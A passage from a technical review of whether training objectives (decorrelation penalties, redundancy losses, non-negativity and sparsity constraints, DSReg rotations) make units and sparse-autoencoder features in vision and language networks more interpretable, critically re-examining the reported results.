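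The 80% accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range, and accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones. People would pass the test with extreme images even for the mixed unit u, because anyone can tell dogs indoors from outdoor scenes without dogs.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The ResNet had the higher raw score in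 the original test, but the transformer scored higher relative to these baselines. Small differences between networks are therefore unreliable, which would matter when comparing two training losses.

### Sparse autoencoders across vision encoders

Colin and colleagues changed the task and tested sparse autoencoder features instead of units. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. Participants saw images that activate a feature, with the relevant regions marked, and clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. A click where the feature responds most strongly scores 100, and chance is 50.

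A transformer trained with labels scored 86. Among networks of the same size, CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned images, scored 79.7 and 71.4, while DINOv3 and DINOv2, which learn from images alone, scored 79.6 and 71. When other participants described features in their own words, their descriptions also agreed most for the label-trained network. Participants were most confident about DINOv2 despite its low score, so their confidence did not reliably indicate how well they understood the features.

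The best predictor of a network's score was how tightly its features focus on small regions of an image (rank correlation 0.91, but across only six networks). DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored much higher than DINOv2. This suggests that a training objective can make features easier to interpret, but the relevant property was locality rather than low correlation between features. The networks also differ in training data, so the loss was again not the only variable.

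None of the recent sparse-autoencoder comparisons described here includes an encoder trained with a redundancy objective. A comparison that did would test something different from the single-unit tests, because a sparse autoencoder learns its own directions. Its weights can compensate for any rotation of the encoder's output, just as a learned projector's can. A good result would show that the network has interpretable features, but not that they line up with its units.

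*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares an encoder's own units with those of a sparse autoencoder, using an automatic score. A unit gets a high monosemanticity score if the images that activate it have similar representations in a reference encoder. In the last layer of a CLIP network, the average score was 0.48 for the encoder's own units and about 0.62 for the sparse autoencoder's. The same comparison on Barlow Twins and SimCLR would show whether the autoencoder raises the score less when the network was trained with a redundancy objective.

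The score works for comparisons within one encoder, but it is risky to use across encoders. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored features from two networks, using each network's own representations as the reference. VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, scored about 0.97, and DINOv2 scored between 0.32 and 0.37. With CLIP as the reference for both, every score was between 0.67 and 0.68. VideoMAE's apparent threefold advantage came mostly from how each network arranges its representations.

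Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, traced this problem to the similarity between arbitrary pairs of images. The average cosine similarity is 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another network trained on images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. Scores based on these encoders are also highest for CLIP and lowest for DINOv3. In CLIP, even a feature that responds to unrelated images looks fairly coherent, because the embeddings of unrelated images are already similar.

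This would distort comparisons involving redundancy objectives in particular, because the representation has no negative values but the embedding does. Cosine similarity was an awkward measure of what their projectors do for the same reason. If units are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, a ReLU alone raises the average similarity between two images from about 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. The score could therefore change considerably between embedding and representation even if the features mean the same thing.

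Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no reference encoder. For every image, they list which of the sparse autoencoder's features are active. A feature scores highly if the images that activate it also share many other active features. Its score is the average of |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| over pairs of these images, where A and B are the sets of features active in each image. A feature for bird wings should score highly, since beaks and feathers tend to be present too. The differences between encoders were smaller with this score than with the similarity-based one.

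The new score has its own bias, because it is higher for concepts that occur in predictable contexts. A feature that responded only to the colour red would score poorly, because red appears on apples, cars and signs. A comparison of Barlow Twins with SimCLR using this score would therefore also need human tests, especially if the redundancy term makes a network keep properties, such as colour, that occur in many settings.

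## Decorrelation penalties in language models

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic units, which each respond to a single property of the text, such as being in French, are worth having in language models. One group trains models to rely less on these units, while another tries to produce more of them using a decorrelation penalty like those in Barlow Twins and VICReg. Both groups report better task scores.

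### Training models to have fewer monosemantic units

The argument for fewer monosemantic units starts from a comparison of small and large models. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) switched off units that respond to French in Pythia models, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. Loss on French text rose more in a model with 70 million parameters than in one with 6.9 billion. They took this as a hint that large models do better partly because they have fewer monosemantic units, and they tried to reduce the number of these units in small networks.

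To find such units during training, without labelled concepts, they compare a unit's current value z with its past mean z̄ and variance S²:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

A high φ means the unit is far from its usual value. This is taken as a sign of monosemanticity, because a unit that responds to one concept should rarely be active. But φ reflects only how rarely the unit is active. A unit that outputs 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest has φ = 99 whenever it is active, whether that 1% is all French text or a mixture of French text, recipes and computer code.

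Replacing a high-scoring unit's value with its mean can backfire, because the gradient may then strengthen the unit's original response. Wang and colleagues therefore reverse the gradient:

z′ = −z + [z̄ + z]

The gradient treats the part in square brackets as a constant. The next layer receives z̄, while the update moves z towards its mean.

The method produced small gains. Fine-tuning BERT, a text encoder trained to fill in hidden words, with the method raised its average score on language tests from 79.6 to 80.5. Over 40% of that gain came from one test, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. Three image classifiers gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points. In one of these classifiers, a training update lowered φ by an average of 0.013% with the method and 0.003% without it. This shows that the method pushes φ in the intended direction, but not that the trained networks had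 fewer units devoted to one concept.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, applied the idea to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. It also checked φ against sparse probing, which searches labelled text for single units that predict a concept. The ten units ranked most monosemantic by sparse probing had a higher φ when their concept was present than when it was absent, and a higher φ than randomly chosen units. So monosemantic units tend to have a high φ, but a high φ doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic, since a unit that responds to several concepts can score just as high if it responds rarely.

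The pretraining experiment used Pythia models of three sizes, each trained for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The penalty on log (z − z̄)² applied only to the 2% of units with the highest φ in two middle layers. With the penalty, average accuracy on three sets of questions, without worked examples, rose by about one point at every size. But in the 410-million-parameter model, ordinary dropout matched the penalty's average of 53.0%. On one of the three sets, whose questions mostly have four possible answers, every model scored below 25%, roughly the chance level, so differences there mean little. The results are equally consistent with a general benefit from regularisation and a specific benefit from polysemantic units.

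### A penalty to encourage monosemantic units

Yan, Xiang and colleagues argue for the opposite policy in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They first dispute the trend with size, using a proxy that multiplies a unit's bias by the length of its input weights. In an idealised model with n mutually exclusive features spread around a circle, this product equals

cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This measure is 0 for four features, −0.45 for five and −1 for six, so a lower value suggests that more features share the space. By this measure, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model is more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion model. GPT-2 models show no consistent trend either. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues used φ and found a steady decline across Pythia models, so the apparent trend depends on the proxy.

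Yan and colleagues then turn to changes within a single model during preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, DPO minimises

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Their method, DecPO, adds a penalty on the activations z of one layer:

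L = L_DPO + 0.0001 ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

The penalty is the sum of squared differences between an activation correlation matrix and the identity matrix.

They tested DecPO on three tasks with models from the Llama family. In the toxicity task, the model continues a text that invites an offensive response. In cognitive reframing, it replaces a negative thought about a situation with a positive one. In the sycophancy task, it reads a user's profile and should choose the answer that doesn't match the user's views. The table gives the percentage of successful responses under plain DPO, DPO with an L1 penalty on total activity, and DecPO, in that order.

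| Model | Toxicity | Cognitive reframing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 44.0 / 50.0 / 56.0 | 45.6 / 47.8 / 53.3 | 11.1 / 13.3 / 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 30.0 / 28.0 / 43.0 | 69.5 / 62.8 / 75.8 | 68.0 / 67.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 56.0 / 58.0 / 57.0 | 78.3 / 83.6 / 84.2 | 13.3 / 11.1 / 17.8 |

DecPO beats plain DPO in all nine comparisons. In Yan and colleagues' table, the L1 penalty is one point ahead of DecPO on toxicity for Llama 3, although they write that DecPO beats the L1 penalty everywhere.

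GPT-3.5 judged every response. For toxicity, it was instructed to accept only harmless continuations that did not refuse the task. The Llama 2 base model's rise from 44% to 56% could therefore reflect fewer harmful responses, fewer refusals, or both. Chat models often refused, which helps explain why the base model scored higher than its chat version.

The tests may also have been small. All the toxicity scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test of 100 prompts. In that case, the gap of 12 points is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. The sycophancy scores for Llama 3 would fit a test of 45 questions, which would make the gain over DPO two answers. Performance also depended strongly on which layer received the penalty. Middle layers worked best for toxicity and early ones for cognitive reframing, so part of the gain could come from choosing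 a good layer for each task. Still, all nine results improved, which is some evidence that the penalty helps.

### Whether the units became monosemantic

A better score on these tasks doesn't show that any unit became easier to interpret. To assess interpretability, Yan and colleagues rely on proxies, mainly a decorrelation score, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. This score compares two inputs over all units, whereas a redundancy objective compares two units over many inputs.

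In the dog example, four of the six pairs of photographs have a cosine similarity of 0 and two have −1, both in the clean code and in its rotated, mixed version. Both versions therefore have a decorrelation score of 1.33. Adding a third unit that always outputs 2 to the clean code would lower its score to 0.44, although the original two units would still respond to the same concepts.

It is less clear whether the penalty compares inputs or units. If z has one row per input, zzᵀ compares inputs, and the penalty resembles the contrastive criterion in Garrido and colleagues' theorem. If z has one row per unit, zzᵀ compares units, and the penalty is a redundancy penalty like those in Barlow Twins and VICReg, which Yan and colleagues cite as precedents. Neither version selects monosemantic units, because rotating the activations of a perfect solution leaves the penalty at zero. The version that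 compares units also permits superposition, as the pentagon showed.

Yan and colleagues justify the penalty with the toy model, where WᵀW measures interference. Let each column of X hold the features of one input, so that the activations are Z = WX. Then

ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX

They argue that if WᵀW is diagonal and XᵀX is the identity, ZᵀZ is diagonal too. This holds when each input contains exactly one feature and no two inputs share one, because the columns of Z are then the feature directions. A real sentence has many features, such as its language, topic and tone, so two sentences can have similar activations because they share features, even if no feature directions overlap. Pushing their activations apart could then remove shared information instead of interference.

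The second proxy, for sparsity, is the variance of an activation vector's values across units. Yan and colleagues find that this variance is higher after DecPO than after DPO in the deeper layers. But variance also grows with the size of the activations. The vector (2, 2, −2, −2) has a variance of 4 with every unit active, while (1, 0, 0, 0) has a variance of 0.19 with only one active. Even a truly sparse unit can respond to several concepts, as the mixture of French text, recipes and computer code showed.

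As evidence that the units have meaning, they project the most prominent units of each layer onto the model's vocabulary and list the tokens that those units promote most. In a model trained on the toxicity data, the last layer's list includes "killed", "destroyed" and "injured", while the first layer's contains mostly word fragments. The published lists come only from models trained with DecPO, so they show a difference between layers but not an effect of the penalty. Any language model would be expected to show some difference, because the last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token. The lists also don't show which inputs activate a unit, so a unit that promotes violent words could still respond to several unrelated things.

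Yan and colleagues did not train a sparse autoencoder on the models before and after DecPO, or have raters judge units without knowing which model they came from. Their explanation of the better scores doesn't require monosemantic units. They suggest that DPO overfits by widening the gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected responses without limit, and that diverse representations prevent this. But DecPO increased that gap on both training and held-out data, which would be unexpected if it worked by limiting the gap. A simpler possibility is that the penalty makes different inputs easier to tell apart.

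The two sides may be compatible, because one network can satisfy both. Suppose two independent concepts each have the value 1 in 5% of texts and 0 in the rest. If each has its own unit, φ is 19 when that unit is active. If a 45-degree rotation mixes them, a text that contains one of the two gives a φ of only 8.5 on one unit and 10.5 on the other. The rotation doesn't change the similarities between texts, and the correlation between the units stays at zero. A network could therefore become less monosemantic by Wang and colleagues' measure without doing worse on Yan and colleagues' measures.

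Sparse probing before and after each kind of training would be a more direct test. It would measure how well the best single unit predicts each concept in a labelled set, and a comparison with randomly rotated activations would show whether the concepts' alignment with individual units had changed.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg for sentences

Researchers have also tried redundancy objectives on text in a form closer to the original. The first difficulty is making two views of a sentence. SimCSE, a contrastive method, runs the same sentence through BERT twice with dropout, which zeroes different units each time. *UNSEE* (Çağatan, 2024) replaced SimCSE's contrastive loss with Barlow Twins, VICReg and two other losses that don't explicitly push different sentences apart. Performance dropped badly, apparently because the representations collapsed.

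The remedy was to take the second view from a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights. With this change and some tuning, VICReg averaged 46.4 over 56 text datasets, Barlow Twins 45.8 and SimCSE 45.5, compared with 38.3 for the untuned BERT encoder. The redundancy objectives did better than SimCSE at retrieving documents but worse at judging how similar two sentences are. BYOL, which has no correlation penalty, also averaged 45.5, so most of the improvement over BERT doesn't depend on decorrelation.

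The batches in the tuned runs held only 32 sentences. If the embedding had 768 units, like BERT's output, the bound of Garrido and colleagues implies a typical correlation of at least 0.17 within a batch, so the networks could not have come close to full decorrelation by that measure. Çağatan compares task scores, which don't show what individual units came to represent.

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, pretrained encoders with the same kinds of loss on 3 million English sentences. They made two views of each sentence, either by masking 15–20% of the tokens in both copies or by replacing 15–20% of the tokens in only one copy with different ones that BERT proposed. They then froze each encoder and tested it on two tasks: telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

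| Loss | Reviews: masking | Reviews: replacement | Sentence pairs: masking | Sentence pairs: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 64.3% | 62.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| VICReg | 63.1% | 59.1% | 43.9% | 41.6% |
| BYOL | 50.2% | 61.8% | 34.3% | 44.0% |

BERT's usual training, which predicts the hidden tokens themselves, reached 81.9% on reviews (chance is about 50%) and 59.7% on sentence pairs (chance is about 33%). With masking, the two redundancy objectives, Barlow Twins and VICReg, kept useful information, while BYOL stayed near chance. With replacement, BYOL did about as well as Barlow Twins and better than VICReg. So explicit decorrelation seems to matter most when the views alone don't prevent collapse.

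The way the views are made probably also explains part of the gap to BERT. Cropping a photograph of a dog usually leaves a dog, but replacing one word can turn "a good film" into "a bad film". The invariance term then pushes the embeddings of opposite opinions together, and a correlation penalty cannot restore the lost distinction. Dinh and Vo give a related reason for failures with masking. A masked part of a sentence can have several reasonable completions, and a network that must predict a single embedding for it learns their average, which may not match any of them.

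As of December 2026, no one appears to have pretrained a large language model with a penalty on correlation between units and then tested what its single units represent. Dinh and Vo came closest in how they trained their models, but they measured classification and retrieval.

### Predicting embeddings alongside words

Other researchers keep word prediction and add a loss on embeddings. Their methods follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts the embedding of one view from that of another. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) applied this idea to large language models. The two views can be an English description and the code it describes (*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, 2025). The method improved fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on several benchmarks, but it needs such paired data.

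Later versions of LLM-JEPA aim to remove the need for paired text and code or to stabilise training. *Semantic Tube Prediction* doesn't need such pairs, according to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026). Nam's *DLLM-JEPA* applies the idea to models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words, and makes both views by masking one input to different degrees. It gained 1.8 points on a set of school mathematics problems. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory of earlier training pairs and reports further gains over LLM-JEPA. These results concern task performance. Dinh and Vo note that LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA keep a word-prediction loss, so their results don't show what a loss on embeddings would teach a language model by itself.

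One small experiment measured what kind of information such a loss preserves. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained two text encoders on Wikipedia, one to predict masked words only and one to predict both masked words and embeddings. On the second encoder, probes for surface information about words were 5.5 to 9.1 points less accurate, while probes for meaning differed by less than one point either way. The embedding loss therefore seems to have made the encoder keep less information about exact wording without making meaning easier to extract.

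This evidence is weak because both encoders did poorly on the tasks that depend on meaning. On a task with three possible answers, the probes scored 32.6% and 33.3%, no better than guessing. The embedding loss rewards cosine similarity and contains no correlation penalty. Boukhari suggests trying VICReg and Barlow Twins instead in future work.

### Penalising overlap between features

A penalty can also act on estimated feature directions instead of units, which targets interference directly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with the loss

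‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σⱼ Σₖ<ⱼ (fⱼ·fₖ)²

The autoencoder's loss combines the relative error in rebuilding an activation x as x̂ with a penalty on overlap between the directions fⱼ of the dictionary's features. The autoencoder was placed in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. Its feature directions were fixed, and the rest of the model was adapted around them. The dictionary has 65,536 features for a layer of 2,304 units, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on total overlap, which implies that a typical pair must overlap by at least about 0.02.

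To test interference, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that each respond to a man's first name. They took 30 mathematics problems about a man and, while the model solved each one, replaced the feature for his name with the feature for another name. Across 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the overlap penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy did not change significantly.

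Other measures of interference improved less consistently. One is the share of an answer's wording that stays the same after a swap, since ideally only the name should change. This share was 76.3% without the penalty and 77.3% with the strongest one, but it was lower with the two weaker penalties. Names are an easy case, since changing one doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The decorrelation penalty made features easier to swap by reducing their overlap, but it did not change their scores on standard interpretability tests.

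## Self-supervised objectives that tie concepts to single units

The overlap penalty of Miller and colleagues doesn't favour any particular axes, and neither does a correlation penalty once the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. To tie concepts to single units, training also needs a constraint or penalty that discourages mixing between units. Researchers have tried forbidding negative outputs, requiring many outputs to be zero, and penalising units that affect many parts of the input.

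### Forbidding negative outputs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, added a ReLU to the end of SimCLR's projector, so every unit of the embedding outputs zero or a positive number. They left the rest of the training unchanged. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who trained language models to have fewer monosemantic units.)

Most rotations break this rule by making some values negative. Suppose one image has the embedding (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Rotating by an angle θ turns these into (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). Unless θ is zero, at least one of the four numbers is negative, so the only change still allowed is swapping the two units.

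The argument holds only if there are images whose embeddings lie on the axes. If the two embeddings were (2, 1) and (1, 2), rotating them by up to 26 degrees in either direction would keep every value non-negative, so the units could still mix concepts.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a uniqueness theorem for a simple contrastive loss:

L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x₊)] + E[(f(x)·f(x₋))²]

Here f(x) is the embedding of a view x, x₊ is another view of the same image, and x₋ is a view of an unrelated image. Minimising this loss amounts to factorising a large table that records how often two views come from the same image. If f is required to be non-negative, this becomes non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique. When applied to photographs of faces, that technique finds components that each cover one region of the face.

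The theorem assumes that images fall into hidden groups, and that the two views of an image behave like independent draws from one group. If there are as many units as groups, an ideal embedding has

fᵢ(x) = P(cᵢ|x) / √P(cᵢ)

so unit i outputs the probability that the view belongs to group cᵢ, divided by a constant. This solution is unique, apart from the order of the units, if every group has at least one image that belongs to no other group.

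The proof follows the two-image example. Any two ideal embeddings differ by an orthogonal matrix T. If an image belongs to a single group, its embedding has only one non-zero value, so T turns that embedding into a multiple of one row of T. Embeddings can't contain negative values, so neither can that row. Every group has such an image, so T has no negative entries. Its rows are also perpendicular, and non-negative rows can be perpendicular only if no two of them have a non-zero entry in the same column. T can therefore only reorder the units.

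The theorem ties units to groups of images, and these groups aren't always the concepts people would name. If every view in the dog example shows both the animal and the setting, the photographs form four groups. The ideal embedding then has one unit for dogs indoors, one for dogs outdoors and two for the photographs without dogs. No single unit stands for "dog", but the sum of the two dog units does.

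In ordinary training every image forms its own group, and no embedding has that many units, so the network has to merge groups. The theorem doesn't determine which ones it merges.

### What the non-negative units represent

With the ReLU, about 90% of the embedding's units were zero for a typical CIFAR-10 image, whereas SimCLR's embedding had no zeros. The images that activated a given unit also belonged to the same class more often. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty on total activity to the simple contrastive loss, only 0.03% of outputs became zero and accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.2%. With a ReLU instead of the penalty, 70% of outputs were zero and accuracy was 88.6%.

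They measured disentanglement without labelled factors by estimating how much each unit reveals about an image beyond what all the other units reveal. The table gives averages over the highest-scoring units, multiplied by 100, for networks trained on the 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Units averaged | SimCLR | SimCLR with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best unit | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Best 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
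| Best 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The average over all units barely changes, so the gain for the best 100 must be offset by a loss in the other 1,948. By subtraction, those units average 0.31 with the ReLU and 0.46 without it. The ReLU seems to concentrate distinctive information in a small set of units without increasing the total. Some of the remaining units may be dead. In one of the group's networks, 86 of 512 units were zero for every image.

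A high score also doesn't guarantee that a unit has a single meaning. Two independent Gaussian factors would score the same after a rotation that mixes them, although the measure would detect the mixing in the dog example, where a clean unit adds 1 bit and a mixed one adds only half a bit.

Testing subsets of units gives more direct evidence that the axes matter. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe on 512 of the embedding's 2,048 units, chosen either at random or by highest average activation.

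| Units kept | SimCLR | SimCLR with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |

In SimCLR, which units are kept makes little difference, as one would expect if each concept is spread over all of them. With the ReLU, keeping a random set of units lowers the score by 4.6 points, while keeping a well-chosen set doesn't lower it, so some units carry information that the others lack.

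All of these measurements concern the embedding. A linear probe on the encoder's output scored 69.4% with the ReLU and 68.7% without it, so the constraint did not harm the encoder. These scores don't show whether the encoder's own units came to represent concepts more cleanly.

The evidence is weaker on datasets whose true factors are known. On dSprites, the mutual information gap rose from 0.037 to 0.065, still close to the minimum of zero. That score is biased against wide networks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's augmentations may not suit such simple images.

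The assumption that every group has an image of its own holds only approximately on CIFAR-10. About 70% of the images activated fewer than 20 units, but every image activated at least two. In another test, the two views were different photographs of the same class, so the groups were known. Activity then concentrated in about ten units, matching the ten classes.

### Why a ReLU does less for VICReg

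With VICReg, the same change still allows units that mix concepts. Adding a constant to a unit's output affects none of the loss's three terms, because they depend only on differences between views, variances and covariances. In the dog example, the mixed units u and v range from −√2 to √2. Adding √2 to both makes them non-negative, so they pass through a ReLU unchanged and the loss stays at zero. Barlow Twins also allows this, because it subtracts each unit's mean. A contrastive loss penalizes the added constant, because raising every output makes the outputs for unrelated images more similar.

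The two kinds of loss also treat joint activity differently. In Wang and colleagues' ideal solution, if the groups don't overlap, the product of any two units averages zero. When the units are non-negative, this means no image activates both. Zero covariance is a looser condition. Two independent units that are each active for half of all images have zero covariance, but a quarter of images activate both.

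Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, trained both versions on the 100-class ImageNet subset. With a ReLU, 0.9% of SimCLR's embedding values were non-zero, compared with 71% of VICReg's. This reasoning predicts the direction of that gap. On the encoder's output, VICReg scored 84.5% with a ReLU and 84.2% without one.

### Matching a sparse distribution

The main proposal of Kuang and colleagues is to change LeJEPA's Gaussian target. Their method, Rectified LpJEPA, puts a ReLU on the embedding and trains the units to behave like independent draws of

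y = ReLU(μ + ε)

where the noise ε has a density proportional to exp(−|ε|ᵖ/(pσᵖ)). The noise is Gaussian for p = 2 and follows a Laplace distribution for p = 1. The shift μ sets the sparsity. At μ = 0, half of the target's values are zero. At μ = −2.5, with p = 2 and σ = 1, more than 99% are.

A Gaussian target looks the same from every direction, which lets SIGReg compare each projection with a fixed formula. A rectified target looks different from different directions, so Kuang and colleagues compare samples instead:

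1. Draw a batch of samples Y from the target, as large as the batch of embeddings Z.
2. Project both onto a random direction c, which leaves one number per sample.
3. Sort the two lists and average the squared differences between them.

Training repeats this for 8,192 directions at every step and adds the usual agreement term.

The new target closes VICReg's loophole by fixing each unit's mean and its share of zeros. When μ is negative, it also requires units to be both independent and rarely active, the combination Barlow came to favour.

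The table compares single training runs with a ResNet-50 encoder on the 100-class subset. "Non-zero" is the share of embedding values that are not zero.

| Method | Non-zero | Probe on encoder | Probe on embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 100% | 84.8% | 79.5% |
| VICReg | 100% | 84.2% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | 100% | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| SimCLR with ReLU | 0.9% | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Rectified, p = 2, μ = 0 | 73% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
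| Rectified, p = 1, μ = 0 | 69% | 84.7% | 80.4% |
| Rectified, p = 2, μ = −2.5 | 2.2% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| Rectified, p = 1, μ = −3 | 1.0% | 82.7% | 71.9% |

Moderate sparsity does not lower accuracy here. Compared with LeJEPA, extreme sparsity lowers accuracy by about 2 to 3 points on the encoder and 8 to 12 on the embedding. When about 1% of values are non-zero, SimCLR with a ReLU has considerably higher embedding accuracy than the rectified method. On the encoder, it scored 0.9 points below plain SimCLR in this comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues found a gain of 0.7, so the ReLU's effect on accuracy is small and could be positive or negative.

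Reading the constrained units requires using the embedding, which scores about 4 to 5 points lower than the encoder even in the less sparse networks. Ordinary SimCLR shows a similar drop, so the constraint isn't the cause.

At μ = 0, the target was for half of the values to be zero, but only about 30% were after training. The method also started slowly on the full ImageNet, scoring 58.0% after 100 epochs, against 60.5% for VICReg. Adding the embedding's main directions of variation to the random test directions raised its score to 60.6%, probably because the added directions expose correlations that random ones mostly miss.

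Kuang and colleagues also measured dependence between pairs of units with a normalised version of HSIC. Rectified LpJEPA had less dependence than VICReg, whether or not VICReg used a ReLU. The contrastive networks also had little dependence, so low dependence doesn't require Rectified LpJEPA's target.

### Mixing before the ReLU

A sparse, non-negative target rules out rotations of the final output, but the network can still mix concepts just before the ReLU. Suppose the true factors g are independent standard Gaussian variables, as in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues. One network outputs ReLU(μ + g), so each unit represents one factor. Another outputs ReLU(μ + Qg), where Q is a rotation that mixes all the factors. Both networks match the Gaussian version of the target exactly, because Qg has the same distribution as g.

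If every factor changes between views in the way the theorem assumes, rotating both views leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the agreement term is also the same for the clean network and the mixed one. Rectified LpJEPA with p = 2 therefore has the same loss for both.

Laplace noise removes this symmetry if the factors follow a Laplace distribution. Even then, a flexible encoder could transform the factors into Gaussian variables, rotate them and transform the results back into Laplace variables. The output would still match the target distribution perfectly, so only the agreement term could favour the unmixed factors.

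The paper's tests of meaning don't settle whether individual units each represent a single concept. One test retrieves the images whose embeddings are most similar to that of a given photograph. For a photograph of a tabby cat in front of a laptop, SimCLR returned a mixture of cats and laptops, while most of the sparse networks returned mainly cats. The sparsest rectified network returned almost only laptops, but it returned cats after Kuang and colleagues cropped the laptop out. So the network had kept the information about cats, even though the laptop dominated its response to the full scene.

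The other test marks the image regions that most affect the embedding's squared length. Rotating the embedding changes neither cosine similarity nor squared length, so neither test depends on what individual units represent.

### Choosing the rotation from the input

DSReg, the method of Zheng and colleagues, looks for the axes of Gaussian factors in the relation between the embedding and the input, because no test on the distribution of the embedding can identify them. It starts from a trained LeJEPA network, whose ideal embedding is h = Qz for factors z and an unknown rotation Q. It searches for a second rotation R such that each unit of Rh affects as few parts of the input as possible.

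Suppose an image has five pixels. A lamp changes pixels 1 and 2, and a door changes pixels 3, 4 and 5. If the lamp and the door each have their own unit, there are 2 + 3 = 5 links between units and pixels. If we rotate the two units by 45 degrees, each carries information about both objects, so each is linked to all five pixels and there are ten links. Minimising the number of links therefore undoes the rotation.

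In general, let D be the table of derivatives ∂x/∂z, which records how strongly each factor changes each part of the input. For the rotated units, the table becomes

∂x/∂(Rh) = DQᵀRᵀ

and DSReg minimises the number of entries that aren't zero everywhere. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best R recovers every factor, apart from order and sign, under two conditions in addition to those behind h = Qz.

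The first condition is that no two factors affect exactly the same set of inputs. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. If overall brightness changes all five pixels and the lamp changes two, two units that each represent one factor have seven links in total, while two units that each mix both factors have ten. If both factors change all five pixels, there are ten links either way, so counting links can't separate the factors.

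The second condition is that effects don't cancel. If a pixel's value is z₁ + z₂, it depends on two factors, but after a rotation by 45 degrees it depends on only one unit, so the count for that pixel would be lower for the mixture. This happens when effects are exactly linear. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear effects, recovery was already good when the nonlinear part had a weight of about 10%.

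Real data don't come with derivatives, so DSReg estimates them. It picks a set of images, finds the nearest neighbours of each in the embedding, and fits a linear regression that predicts the input from the embedding within that neighbourhood. With Bₐ as the regression table for image a, and m images in all, it minimises

L(R) = (1/m) Σₐ ‖BₐRᵀ‖₁

The sum of absolute values replaces the count because it is easier to optimise. Zheng and colleagues stress that the method needs no decoder, but it still needs the input, and its local regressions perform a small part of a decoder's function.

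### How well DSReg recovers factors

In the most realistic of their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained an encoder on rendered images with eight independent factors. Each factor controlled the brightness of one coloured part of the image in one image set, and the position of one object along its own lane in another. They paired each unit with one factor and averaged the absolute correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. They also used a handful of labelled images to choose the best single unit for each factor, and measured how well that unit predicted the factor (R²).

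| Measure | Coloured parts: before → after | Moving objects: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with paired factor | 0.625 → 0.958 | 0.591 → 0.961 |
| Prediction from a single unit | −0.08 → 0.88 | −0.14 → 0.90 |
| Prediction from all units | 0.92 (unchanged) | 0.92 (unchanged) |

Before the rotation, the best single unit predicted its factor worse than a constant guess, although a probe on all units predicted it well. After the rotation, one unit predicted the factor nearly as well as the whole embedding. A rotation fitted with the true factors did no better than DSReg, while rotations based only on the distribution of the embedding, such as FastICA, left the factors mixed.

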